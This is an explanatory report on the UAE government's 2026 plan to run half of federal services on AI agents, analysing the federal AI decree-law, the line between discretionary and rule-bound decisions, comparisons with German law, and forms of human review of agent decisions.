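# Accountability and human oversight of AI agents in the UAE government

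## The plan to run half of federal government work on AI agents

On 23 April 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. The programme, which officials call the Agentic AI Project, includes tax audits, public purchasing and services for residents and businesses, where a mistake can cause someone to lose money or a legal right. People affected by a decision will want to know who made it, who can change it, and who is accountable if it was wrong.

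### Agents, federal entities and some terms of public law

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools, instead of only answering a question. For example, a chatbot can explain a tax filing rule, while an agent assigned to check a company's tax return could fetch the return, compare it with payment records, pick out the entries that do not match, write to the company for invoices and, if its operators allow it, issue a demand for the difference. The federal government has had a tax auditing agent since May 2026, one of the first four agents it launched. According to Dubai Protocol, a Dubai government website, its purpose is to improve data verification and tax review and to shorten audits. The steps described above are a general illustration, not an account of how this agent works.

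The official portal of the UAE Government (2026) describes a simpler arrangement for ordinary users, who explain in their own words what they need. An assistant then finds the right service, gathers the information, completes "permitted actions" and follows up on the request. Oversight of the assistant depends largely on which actions are permitted and who permits them.

A federal entity is a ministry or authority of the central government. Each emirate also has its own government. A company in Dubai, for example, pays corporate tax to a federal authority but applies to Dubai Municipality, an emirate body, for a building permit. Dubai and Abu Dhabi run their own AI programmes, which are not part of the federal target. Menon's *Dubai brings 50-plus entities together at GITEX 2026 to showcase AI vision* describes Dubai's presence at GITEX, a technology fair, and Rasheed's *Abu Dhabi to showcase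 more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* describes Abu Dhabi's. The two levels of government are easy to confuse because Sheikh Mohammed is both prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's media office publishes much of the federal Cabinet's news.

An administrative decision is a decision by a public authority that changes someone's legal position, such as refusing a permit or imposing a fine. Some of these decisions follow mechanically from a rule, as when the law sets a fixed fee for late filing. Others rest on a discretionary power, which a law gives an authority to choose among several lawful outcomes by its own judgement. An official who may waive the late fee, reduce it or charge it in full has such a power. The distinction matters legally in the UAE because the federal decree-law on AI in federal entities (the AI decree-law), announced in December 2026, bars AI systems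 from exercising discretionary powers.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For the company with the tax demand, this means that someone at the authority must be able to give reasons for the demand, and someone else must have the power to examine those reasons and act on what they find.

### The announcement of 23 April 2026

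In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official account of the Cabinet meeting, Sheikh Mohammed describes the goal as a move to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". He says AI models can already manage operations and "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". He calls AI "our government executive partner to support decisions" and expects it to evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time.

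In a post on X the same day, he went further, writing that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time" (Khaleej Times, *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI*, 2026). Within a day, the prime minister had described AI both as an adviser that supports decisions and as a system that makes them, which are different things in law. Neither a press statement nor a post transfers legal power, so the wording is evidence of little beyond what the government wanted.

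The announcement said less about control. It included a phased rollout, with "continuous performance and impact assessment" before wider use, and training for staff. It also made speed of adoption one of the criteria by which the government would judge its ministers and directors general. It did not specify whose approval an agent would need before acting, what would happen after an error, how a person could appeal, or who would be responsible. Performance assessment comes closest to covering these points, but it doesn't provide a remedy for individual errors. A system that halves the average waiting time may pass its assessment even if it has wrongly refused an applicant.

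Other decisions at the same meeting laid the groundwork for agents without mentioning them. The Cabinet made digital records the official source of core data on government services. It also adopted a policy under which entities collect a piece of data once and share it securely. An agent needs this shared data to handle a request across several ministries, but an error in a shared record will affect every entity that uses it. A further guide, on digital projects in general, recommends feasibility studies and pilots.

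A month later, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, made a more modest comparison, telling senior officials that an agent is "like having an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign". Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), which reports his speech, also describes agents managing operations independently, which goes beyond executing assigned tasks.

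### What the 50 per cent measures

Officials have worded the target in several ways. In April, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of half of government "sectors and services", and the press release quoting him added operations. Dubai Media Office's account of a briefing for him in May referred to "processes and services". The Cabinet that month settled on "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations", according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. By August the phrase was "operations, services, and tasks", in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), and in November it was "sectors, services and processes", in Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*.

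These units differ in size. A sector such as health contains many services, and one service contains many tasks. None of these texts specifies which unit to count, what total the half is taken from, or what share of a service an agent must perform before the service counts as converted.

Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 digital services in 2025, according to tbreak, a technology site that cites the government's results. Half would be about 817 services or 154 million transactions, and the government might reach the transaction figure by converting a small number of very busy services. Neither figure is officially linked to the target, and neither includes internal work such as recruitment or accounting. The project appears to set separate targets for internal and public work, since one of its teams has to convert 50 per cent of institutional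 operations and another has to convert 50 per cent of services.

The deadline is a little loose as well. Two years from the announcement is April 2028, while the government portal has "by 2028".

The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the risk to accountability. The government could reach it mostly by having agents handle enquiries and appointment bookings, which would affect few people's legal position, or by having them issue a large number of refusals, fines and assessments, which would affect many people's.

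### Who runs the programme

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the project. He chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews the project's progress. The government renamed the council, previously the Ministerial Development Council, in April 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*.

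Al Gergawi is responsible for carrying out the plan. The April announcement put him in charge of a taskforce, and by May he was chairman of the Agentic AI Project Executive Committee. Other official texts mention a National Committee but don't explain how it relates to the Executive Committee. At a retreat in Abu Dhabi on 20 May, he presented five tracks, each with its own leader, to more than 400 senior officials.

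| Track | Leader | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and Training | Ohood Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future | Train 80,000 federal employees, to give them the output of 800,000 |
| AI Technologies and Data | Omar Sultan Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence | Procedures for adopting AI assistants, approved guidelines and systems, secure infrastructure |
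| Operations and Institutional Support | Maryam Al Hammadi, Minister of State and Secretary General of the Cabinet | Move half of institutional operations to agents |
| Strategy and Governance | Huda Al Hashimi, Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Strategic Affairs | Make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent |
| Government Services | Mohammed bin Tuleiah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Government Knowledge Exchange | Move half of government services to agents |

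The track with "governance" in its name has targets for speed and quality, but none for review or redress. Its target of doubling accuracy is hard to interpret. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, an office that already gets more than half of them right cannot double it. The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November has different targets. According to Gokulan, they are to cut the time for completing operations and developing strategies by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, and run at least 90 per cent of agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure.

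The third track will convert operations including internal audit, human resources, finance and procurement. Internal auditors check the work of the rest of a ministry, so agents may examine transactions that other agents carried out.

Below the tracks, each federal entity has a team under its own minister or head. The Cabinet assigned these teams both to convert the entity's work and to set the targets and indicators for evaluating the conversion. The first services on the Cabinet's list are for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public.

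In June the government added a permanent institution, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with Al Olama as chairman. It reports directly to the Cabinet. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the authority absorbed the functions of the UAE Data Office, the digital government sector of the telecommunications regulator, and the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. Its remit is mainly federal, though it must also align federal digital projects with those of the emirates.

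The Authority both promotes AI and governs it. It leads the national AI strategy, works to raise the digital economy's contribution to national output, operates AI-powered data platforms and oversees the design of digital services. It also sets standards for managing AI and data and ensures that federal entities follow them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* calls this a "dual mandate" and expects standards on auditing models, testing for bias and escalating high-impact decisions. The official description of the Authority's functions is more general and doesn't mention any of these.

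The combination can be defended because people who build and run such systems know where they fail, and a single rulebook is easier to follow than three. But a strict finding against a widely used agent would slow the programme the Authority exists to advance, and it might concern a service whose design the Authority oversaw. The chairman also leads the project's technology track, and the Cabinet above him set the adoption target. Supervision may still be rigorous, but that would go against the Authority's own interests.

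### From April to December 2026

- 23 April: Sheikh Mohammed announces the two-year target.
- 18 May: The Cabinet assigns roles to ministries, launches the training of 80,000 employees and approves the first list of services for conversion.
- 20 May: The government launches its first four agents at the Abu Dhabi retreat.
- June: More than 300 officials from 50 federal entities attend a workshop in Dubai and begin a 90-day implementation cycle. On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed approves the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority.
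- 1 July: Sheikh Mansour's council discusses the project's timeframe, stages and tracks, as reported in Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026).
- August: More than 100 federal officials attend a workshop that opens the strategic track, which takes agents into policy-making, foresight and the measurement of government performance. Its motto is "human leads, AI enables".
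- 9 September: The council reviews the results of the first phase and the plans for FedAI, a shared technical system on which federal entities can build and run agents.
- October: Omar Al Olama discloses a "control tower" that tracks the agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.
- 25 November: The Cabinet approves the government's strategy for agentic AI, endorses FedAI and reviews plans for Mira, a personal government assistant due in March 2027. Two days later the government names 17 companies and other partners for FedAI.
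- 8 December: The government announces the AI decree-law, which Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, summarises.

At the June workshop, officials rated candidates for their entities' first projects by transaction volume, impact on beneficiaries, process maturity and data readiness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. The volume and readiness criteria favour routine work. The magazine does not explain whether a large impact on beneficiaries made a service more attractive to convert or called for more caution.

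Each entity was to explore, design and plan, and then launch at least one service or operation. It is unclear how many did. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) describes a first phase of training, surveys and priority-setting, and places the launch of the entities' projects in the next phase. It gives no count of agents in service. The only such figure from an official comes from Al Gergawi, who said in May that his own ministry was running about 140 agentic assistants on a platform called GovAI.

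The government's first four AI agents were already more than six months old when it announced the AI decree-law. At that point, the Cabinet had not yet issued the general regulations the law provides for.

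## Whether an agent decides or only assists

In an official decision, an AI agent can assist an official, who then decides, carry out a decision that a rule has already fixed, or decide by judgement, as an official with a discretionary power does. Broadly, the AI decree-law allows the first two and reserves judgement for the authority, though its exact limits are less clear.

### Assisting, applying a rule and judging

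An agent that handles late filing fees can assist an official, apply a rule or make a judgment. It assists when it looks up the filing date and the company's past record so that an official can use them. It applies a rule when it adds a fixed fee to the company's account, and it makes a judgment when it decides whether to waive that fee.

A rule can fix the outcome and still leave the condition vague. "The authority shall renew the licence if the premises are suitable" leaves the authority no choice once the premises count as suitable, but someone has to judge whether they do. German lawyers call the freedom to choose an outcome *Ermessen* and the margin of assessment in applying a vague condition *Beurteilungsspielraum*. The Arabic summary of the AI decree-law uses *sulta taqdiriyya*, the usual term for discretionary power. It is unclear whether the term also covers the assessment of vague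 conditions. The answer will affect many decisions, because laws often use words like "suitable", "adequate" and "reasonable".

An agent meant only to assist can also end up doing most of the judging, for example when an official approves 300 of its recommendations in an afternoon. The official has formally made those 300 decisions, but makes a decision in practice by reading the recommendation, opening the file and sometimes disagreeing.

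### What the decree-law permits and bars

A federal decree-law has the force of an ordinary federal law. Under article 113 of the UAE constitution, the president and the Cabinet issue decree-laws together when the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, is not in session. The Supreme Council then confirms or annuls them. Before this decree-law, the UAE had no legislation specific to AI, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had guidelines, including an AI ethics guide from December 2022 and a guideline on adopting AI in government services from March 2023.

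Only an official summary of the decree-law is public. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) carries it at length in Arabic, and Emarat Al Youm (2026) prints the same text, crediting WAM, the state news agency. The summary omits the law's number and effective date, so it is unclear whether the law is in force. It also paraphrases the provisions, and the full text may define terms that the summary does not.

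The stated purpose is to make government work more efficient, improve services and speed up safe adoption of the technology, while ensuring legality, accountability and appropriate human oversight. Federal entities may use AI systems in exercising their powers and making their decisions without a separate amendment to each statute. Statutes usually give a power to a named holder, such as a minister or an authority. Without a general permission, a trader fined by an agent could argue that the statute empowered only the authority's officials. The government would then have to amend its statutes one by one to remove the objection.

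Under the decree-law, AI systems assist federal entities. They do not replace the entities or acquire their powers, and using them does not count as delegation, the legal transfer of a power to decide from its holder to someone else. A minister who delegates the signing of permits to an undersecretary, for example, gives the undersecretary authority to decide, but an agent receives no such authority. If an agent produces a refusal, the refusal is legally the ministry's, and the ministry cannot defend itself by blaming the system.

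This establishes whose decision it is, but not how much the ministry's staff took part in making it. The Arabic summary suggests that they may take very little part. It refers to decisions "issued by" AI systems and requires humans to review them. The review may take different forms unless a law in force expressly forbids taking the decision automatically, so automatic decisions appear to be lawful where no statute forbids them. English accounts of the law omit this detail. *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*, a list of the main provisions from the radio station TAG 91.1, mentions only "outputs" where the Arabic lists decisions, recommendations, procedures and outputs. Al Amir likewise refers to "AI-generated outputs", and neither account mentions statutes that forbid automation.

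A system may not take the authority's place in exercising a discretionary power, although the authority may use it for analysis and for preparing recommendations. TAG 91.1 gives this rule in two forms. In its article, AI systems may not "replace" the competent entity in exercising discretion, which matches the Arabic, while in its list they may not "exercise" discretionary powers at all. The difference matters if an agent drafts a decision and an official signs it without changing a word. The agent has arguably not replaced the official, who was free to refuse, but it is harder to maintain that the agent exercised no discretion.

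### Which bodies and tools the decree-law covers

The decree-law applies to federal entities, their committees, and any organisations or people they entrust with tasks connected to government work. It therefore still applies when a ministry hires a company to run its agents. For example, it covers the company's processing of permit applications for the ministry, but not the AI the company uses to recruit its own staff.

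It does not cover private businesses or free zones, which are areas with their own rules for companies. Financial free zones also have their own civil and commercial laws. A contractor with its office in a free zone might seem to be both included as a contractor and excluded by its location, and the summary does not settle which rule prevails. Emirate governments are not on the list of covered bodies either, so an agent that decided building permits for Dubai Municipality would need a different legal basis. The Cabinet may also regulate the use of AI in some professions that federal entities supervise, if the head of the supervising entity proposes it. The summary does not list these professions.

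The decree-law also excludes uses that only generate content, analyse information or offer suggestions, and that cannot independently decide how the work proceeds or carry out procedures through other tools or systems. This roughly separates chatbots from agents. A program that drafts a letter for an official is not covered unless it also acts on its own, for example by sending the letter and updating the applicant's file.

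The exclusion is harder to justify for a tool that recommends whom to audit. A program might compare companies' tax returns with their payment records, give each company a risk score and list the 500 highest-scoring companies for an official. It could not open an audit or write to anyone. Because it would only analyse and suggest, the decree-law would not apply to it under the summary's wording.

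Companies selected for a corporate tax audit in the UAE can expect formal notices, strict deadlines and repeated rounds of questions, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025). The firm says the Federal Tax Authority selects companies by risk indicators, not at random, and made 93,000 inspection visits in 2024, 135 per cent more than in the previous year. In Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE's evolving tax ecosystem*, the authority's director-general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, lists risk assessment among its uses of AI. Neither source describes how much the authority's software can do without an official.

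If such a tool is outside the decree-law, the decree-law's duties to assess risks, review outputs and inform the people affected do not apply to it. A scoring model could then wrongly rate a whole trade as suspicious and lead auditors to hundreds of honest firms without any breach of the decree-law.

Without the exclusion, a ministry might need a formal risk assessment for every translation program and spreadsheet formula. The exclusion also leaves some safeguards in place, because an official still opens the audit and the authority must still follow the ordinary rules of tax procedure. But a tool's ability to act is a poor measure of its influence, because an official with 500 names and no time to look for others will probably audit those 500.

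The decree-law would apply to the audit tool if the program sent the audit notices itself. It might also apply if the program chose which databases to search before scoring a company, because that could count as setting the course of the work. Two tools could therefore give an official the same list, even though only one is subject to the decree-law.

The same problem arises in the Cabinet. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) reports that in September the UAE approved an AI Adviser System for the Cabinet, with 32 assistants that analyse policies, strategies and regulations and make recommendations. If they do only that, they appear to fall outside the decree-law, even though their advice may influence rules that apply to everyone in the country.

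### A licence renewal and a penalty waiver

Two hypothetical cases show how the decree-law would work for tools it covers. In the first, a trader applies to renew a licence. The regulations require the authority to renew it if the trader has paid the fee, holds valid insurance and owes no fines. An agent checks the three records and renews the licence.

The agent has carried out a rule, which the decree-law allows unless the licensing statute expressly forbids automatic decisions. The decree-law also appears to allow a refusal on the same basis. The refusal may be wrong, perhaps because the register still shows a fine that the trader paid last week. The bar on replacing discretion would not help the trader challenge such an error of fact.

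The UAE already automates similar decisions. Gulf News reports that self-service kiosks refund value added tax (VAT) to tourists with no official involved, taking an average of one minute and ten seconds in the first quarter of 2026. The VAT refund for Emiratis who build a new home is only partly automatic. The system creates the request when the municipality issues a building permit or completion certificate, and software checks the amounts and the suppliers' tax registration numbers. The citizen then completes the procedure online. Checking a registration number is a simple lookup, but deciding whether an unusual expense counts as part of building a home could require interpretation.

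A case that looks mechanical can also involve discretion. Suppose the licensing law lets the authority renew a licence in exceptional circumstances even if the applicant fails one condition. An agent that applies only the three conditions will refuse everyone who fails one, and nobody will have considered the exception. On a strict reading, the agent has taken the authority's place, because refusing amounts to deciding not to use the exceptional power. The authority could avoid this by letting the agent grant renewals and having an official examine each proposed refusal.

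In the other case, the same trader files a tax return nine days late, receives a fixed penalty and asks the authority to waive it because of a hospital stay. The law allows the authority to waive all, part or none of the penalty. An agent may confirm the dates, summarise the hospital's letter, look up how officials treated similar requests and recommend waiving half, but an official must make the decision. If the agent sends the answer itself, it exercises a discretionary power in place of the authority, which the decree-law forbids.

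The authority might try to turn the judgement into a rule by adopting a guideline that grants a full waiver when a trader's first late return is less than ten days late, and could let an agent apply it. The argument for this is that officials exercised their discretion when they wrote the guideline, and that it will treat traders more consistently than different officials would. The argument against is that the legislator gave the authority discretion so that it could respond to circumstances no guideline lists. A trader who was eleven days late because of emergency surgery would be refused automatically, even though a waiver makes sense in such a case.

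The second argument seems stronger for refusals than for approvals. An automatic waiver under a published guideline harms nobody in particular, and an official can still consider everyone who does not qualify. But under the summary's wording, even the automatic waiver is questionable, because granting relief involves discretion as much as refusing it does.

### The first four federal agents

The agents the government launched on 20 May 2026 seem mostly to assist. The descriptions below come from Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, and the right-hand column is inferred from them.

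| Agent | Official description | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Supports procurement teams and streamlines sourcing | Assists staff |
| Tax auditing | Improves data verification, tax review and audit times | Assists staff or applies rules |
| Customer happiness | Gives service staff quick access to information | Assists staff |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps technical teams solve problems | Assists staff and acts on computer systems |

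The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) defines AI agents in general as capable of making decisions with limited supervision. The official descriptions don't show any of the four agents making a decision about a person or a company. Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) calls them assistants.

The customer happiness agent, one of the government's first four agents, may not count as an agent under the decree-law. If it only finds information for staff while they talk to customers, it fits the exclusion for tools that analyse and suggest. Bad information from it could still do harm, for example if it led an employee to tell a resident that a permit was unnecessary.

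Judging by its description, the technical support agent has the most freedom to act, since it "manages" IT services. Its actions affect servers and user accounts and rarely change anyone's legal position, though they could if, for example, a locked account kept a company from meeting a filing deadline.

In government procurement, an agent could apply a simple rule, such as one that disqualifies late bids. Scoring a bid's quality requires judgement, and rejecting a bidder can have legal consequences. The official description mentions only support for the procurement team, which suggests that the team still chooses the supplier.

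The tax auditing agent is the most difficult case because its description does not name any staff it supports. Audit work can involve applying a rule, such as comparing declared sales with recorded payments, or using judgement, such as estimating the income of a company that has lost its records. The description, a sentence about faster and better audits, does not specify which of these the agent does or whether it can issue a demand for tax. Its permissions inside the tax authority's systems would show both, but the government has not published them.

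### The German rule on fully automated decisions

Germany has had a general rule on automated administrative decisions since January 2017. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The section therefore expressly covers vague conditions such as "suitable", whereas the summary of the UAE decree-law leaves their treatment unclear.

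The two countries also have opposite defaults. A German authority can renew licences automatically only if a legal provision permits automation for that kind of decision, as German road traffic law does for registering vehicles online. A federal authority in the UAE can rely on the general permission in the AI decree-law unless a statute expressly forbids automation. Few older statutes are likely to do so, since their drafters had little reason to forbid something that did not yet exist.

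Tax assessments in Germany come under a separate fiscal code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can provide such a reason by filling in a free-text field on the return, which sends the case to a person. Similarly, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic process would have missed. Either rule would help the trader whose hospital stay does not fit any box on a form.

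The fiscal code also regulates the kind of audit tool that seems to fall outside the UAE decree-law. German tax authorities may use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need closer examination. The systems must also select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full, and officials must be able to choose cases themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the systems achieve their purpose. Random selection helps reveal scoring errors because officials also examine companies that the system rated low-risk.

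Germany's Section 35a applies only to fully automated decisions, so an authority can avoid it by having an official click "approve" at the end. The UAE decree-law is broader because it covers agents that prepare a decision as well as agents that issue one. Germany's requirement for specific permission is also slow, and a government with a two-year target would have found it hard to amend each statute in time. Under the UAE's faster method, however, legislators do not consider each type of decision before automation begins. The federal entity itself has to check whether a system suits a particular power, and in practice it will often be the first to judge whether that power is discretionary.

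### Does the decree-law contradict the April announcement?

There is a good case that an agent decides rather than only assists. In April the prime minister announced agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making", as Dubai Media Office reported, and wrote that AI was no longer a tool. A week later Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister and chairman of the Federal Tax Authority's board, told the authority to prepare for "self-executing and self-leading" models. maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026) quotes him as expecting systems "capable of making highly accurate decisions" in all aspects of financial management, while staff focus on planning, oversight and innovation.

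Financial management includes many discretionary decisions, such as whether to waive a penalty or let a company pay in instalments. If the ministers meant that agents would make these decisions too, the decree-law rules it out. It gives AI the legal status of an assistant, which is close to that of a tool, and the prime minister had said that AI was no longer just a tool. On this reading, the government's lawyers had to scale back a promise that could not be kept under public law.

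The opposite case relies on what the decree-law permits. It allows federal entities to take decisions using AI, removes the need to amend each statute and provides for review of decisions that AI systems issue. It also excludes tools that can only suggest, which a law meant to limit AI to giving advice would be unlikely to do. On this reading, the word "assist" describes the agent's legal status more than the amount of work it does. The decision still belongs to the ministry even if the agent does everything from opening the file to sending the answer.

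Other official language fits this account. In Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026), Al Gergawi describes an "additional team member" that does tasks "exactly the way you want them done". Such an assistant acts on someone else's authority. The technology's Arabic name also suggests this role. A June headline in Aletihad's Arabic edition pairs the English "Agentic AI" with a term that literally means "assistant AI". Arabic readers of the December summary may therefore have noticed less of a change than English readers who remembered "autonomous". The name is weak evidence, however, since calling a system an assistant does not limit what its operators let it do.

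The second reading is more convincing for decisions fixed by rules, which may make up much of the half of government work that the programme aims to convert. The decree-law gives these decisions the legal basis that the April announcement lacked. The first reading is right about discretionary decisions. Once the decree-law is in force, a minister will probably be able to let an agent refuse licence renewals under fixed criteria, but will break the law by letting one refuse penalty waivers on its own.

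## Which tasks agents may be given and who must approve

Before a ministry can use an agent to renew licences, someone must approve the system for that task. Someone may also have to approve each renewal or refusal.

A ministry needs both to test the whole system and to check individual cases. It might approve a licensing agent that gets 99 per cent of cases right in tests. Over 100,000 renewals, that agent would get about 1,000 wrong, and the ministry would find those errors only if someone checked individual cases or a trader complained. Checking individual cases also misses some errors. Officials who read every refusal the agent proposes will never see the traders whom it wrongly told, at the enquiry stage, that they could not apply. The ministry has to test the whole system to find that fault.

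### Clearing a system for use

The AI decree-law requires federal entities to assess and classify the risks of an AI system before and during its use, and to check that the system suits the power, procedure or service in question. How thorough they must be depends on the kind of use and its level of risk, according to the Arabic summary in Al Bayan.

The risk assessment covers what could go wrong and how serious it would be, while the suitability check covers whether the system can do the job. A language model may read a scanned hospital letter well but still be a poor choice for calculating a late-filing penalty, which a short conventional program gets right every time.

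Assessment during use is important for agents because a ministry can change what an agent does without replacing it. A licensing agent might start by reading three registers and reporting to an official. If the ministry lets it issue refusals six months later, the same program can then close someone's business. The supplier may also switch to a newer underlying AI model, or a new regulation may change the conditions for a licence. Each of these changes is a good reason to repeat the assessment, but the official summary sets no intervals for reassessment and lists no events that require it.

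It names no risk classes either. The European Union's AI Act classifies some uses as high-risk in the law itself, including systems for examining visa and residence applications. In the UAE each entity classifies its own use, so two ministries could rate similar agents differently until the Cabinet sets common classes. The people who rate the risk may also have to convert half of the ministry's work, and a high rating would presumably mean more review and a later launch.

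The duty falls on the federal entity "or the entity concerned", which probably means the committees and contractors that the law also covers. A company that runs an agent for a ministry may therefore have to assess its own product. The company knows the product best but also wants to keep the contract, so the ministry would be unwise to rely on its assessment alone.

### The controls the Cabinet has yet to issue

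The decree-law leaves much of the detail to the Cabinet. The Cabinet is to issue general controls on the use of AI systems, the requirements for using them, their evaluation and the responsibility for supervising them. It may add special controls for particular entities, sectors or kinds of work. On 8 December, TAG 91.1 and Al Amir both wrote that the Cabinet "will issue" the general controls. At that time, federal entities had to classify risks but had no common scale for doing so.

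According to the Arabic summary, the head of a federal entity has to propose special controls to the Cabinet, a step the English accounts leave out. This makes sense because entity heads know their own work better. The head of the tax authority, for example, knows better than the Cabinet where audits go wrong. But the government judges its directors general partly on how fast they adopt AI, which gives them little reason to ask for stricter rules. General controls need no such proposal, so the Cabinet could use them to set minimum requirements for everyone. For the people affected, the most useful requirement would be a list of decisions that always need an official's agreement.

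### Three forms of human review

The decree-law requires human review proportionate to the nature of the use, the level of risk and the system's autonomy. In practice this review takes three forms, although the official summary does not list any.

Prior approval, which engineers call a "human in the loop", means that nothing takes effect until a person agrees. For example, the agent prepares a refusal, and an official reads it and either signs it or sends it back. If the official notices an error, it harms nobody. The drawback is delay, because files wait in a queue, and the longer the queue, the more tempted officials are to clear it quickly.

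Under live supervision, or a "human on the loop", the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. This suits work that takes minutes or hours. If an agent is moving thousands of records to a new database, for example, a supervisor can stop the transfer when errors rise. Live supervision is of little use for a licence refusal, which an agent can send to a trader in a second, before the supervisor has time to read it.

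In later review, a person checks all or some decisions after they have taken effect. This keeps the service fast and costs little, but how many errors the reviewer finds depends on the sample. If an agent decides 10,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, officials who check 200 at random will find one error on average. There is about a 37 per cent chance (0.995 to the power of 200) that they will find none, and they might then conclude that the agent makes no errors. Officials would protect applicants better by checking every refusal and only a sample of the approvals.

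Risk to the person affected seems a better guide than autonomy to how much review an agent needs, and the two can conflict. An agent that drafts recommendations to revoke doctors' licences has little autonomy, since it cannot send anything, but an error could end a career. If autonomy alone set the level of review, that agent would get less than one that reschedules appointments without asking anyone, which poses little risk. Autonomy is still a reason for closer review, because an agent that takes twenty steps on its own can go wrong at more points than one that takes two.

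Proportionality can require an official to read a whole file, or justify a ministry in checking only one decision in a thousand.

### Whether a person must approve every decision

The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) accurately sums up the law in the line "AI-generated decisions, recommendations, and procedures need human review". The law as summarised does not appear to require an official to look at every decision before it goes out, though a reader could easily take the line to mean that it does.

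The clearest evidence that a person need not approve everything in advance is the exception for statutes that expressly forbid automatic decisions, which would otherwise have no purpose. The permission for different forms of oversight also supports this reading, since a single compulsory form would leave no choice.

The Arabic could support the stricter reading because it subjects the system's outputs to both *muraja'a* (review) and *raqaba* (oversight or control), while TAG 91.1 and Al Amir have only "oversight". The permission to vary the form applies to *raqaba*, so a lawyer could argue that someone must still review each decision, however the entity arranges its oversight. But a review can come before or after a decision, and the proportionality requirement covers both review and oversight, so checking a sample might be enough for a low-risk service.

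The volume of government work also makes it unlikely that officials will approve everything agents do. If agents handled half of the 308 million digital transactions that federal entities completed in 2025, and an official spent one minute approving each, the approvals would require about 1,400 full-time employees, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. At ten minutes each, they would require about 14,000, more than a sixth of the 80,000 employees the government plans to train. Many of these transactions are probably simple payments or requests for documents that need no approval, so the actual workload would be smaller. Still, approving every transaction would take little staff time only if officials barely looked at each one. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, give reason to doubt that such brief checks would catch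 many errors.

A person must make the decision if it rests on a discretionary power or if a statute expressly forbids automation. The second condition may be hard to meet. For example, a law that tells an official to hear an applicant in person before deciding clearly assumes that a human will be present, but it does not expressly ban automatic decisions. The ministry would still have to hold the hearing, since the decree-law preserves procedures that other laws require. It is less clear whether an agent could then decide from the transcript.

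### The National Committee's guidance

In August 2026, months before the decree-law, the National Committee for Agentic AI launched a working system for the project and an introductory guide for officials. According to the Emirati news site 24, they are meant to give federal entities common methods of implementation and governance and to speed up the conversion of half of their work.

At the committee's August workshop on strategic work, participants reviewed ways of "identifying and classifying strategic tasks", according to *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*, an article in the UAE defence ministry magazine Al Jundi. They also discussed which tasks to develop first. The article lists seven areas, including policies, government performance and innovation, but gives no criteria for classifying tasks. Each area covers a subject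 and contains both harmless and sensitive tasks. For example, an agent working on government performance might format a chart or produce the score that a department's budget depends on.

Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) says that extending agents into executive decision-making "may well test" the workshop's motto, "human leads, AI enables". According to the same article, the government wants agents to execute decisions in real time without human intervention. The motto is loose enough to allow this, because "leads" can describe both an official who approves every file and a minister who sets a goal in January and reads the results in December.

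The committee's practical guide for designing services, published in Arabic on 21 August, is more specific. Al Bayan carries the state news agency's account. Mohammed bin Tuleiah, who leads the services track, says people want a result rather than a series of procedures, and he measures success by whether the assistant completes the service.

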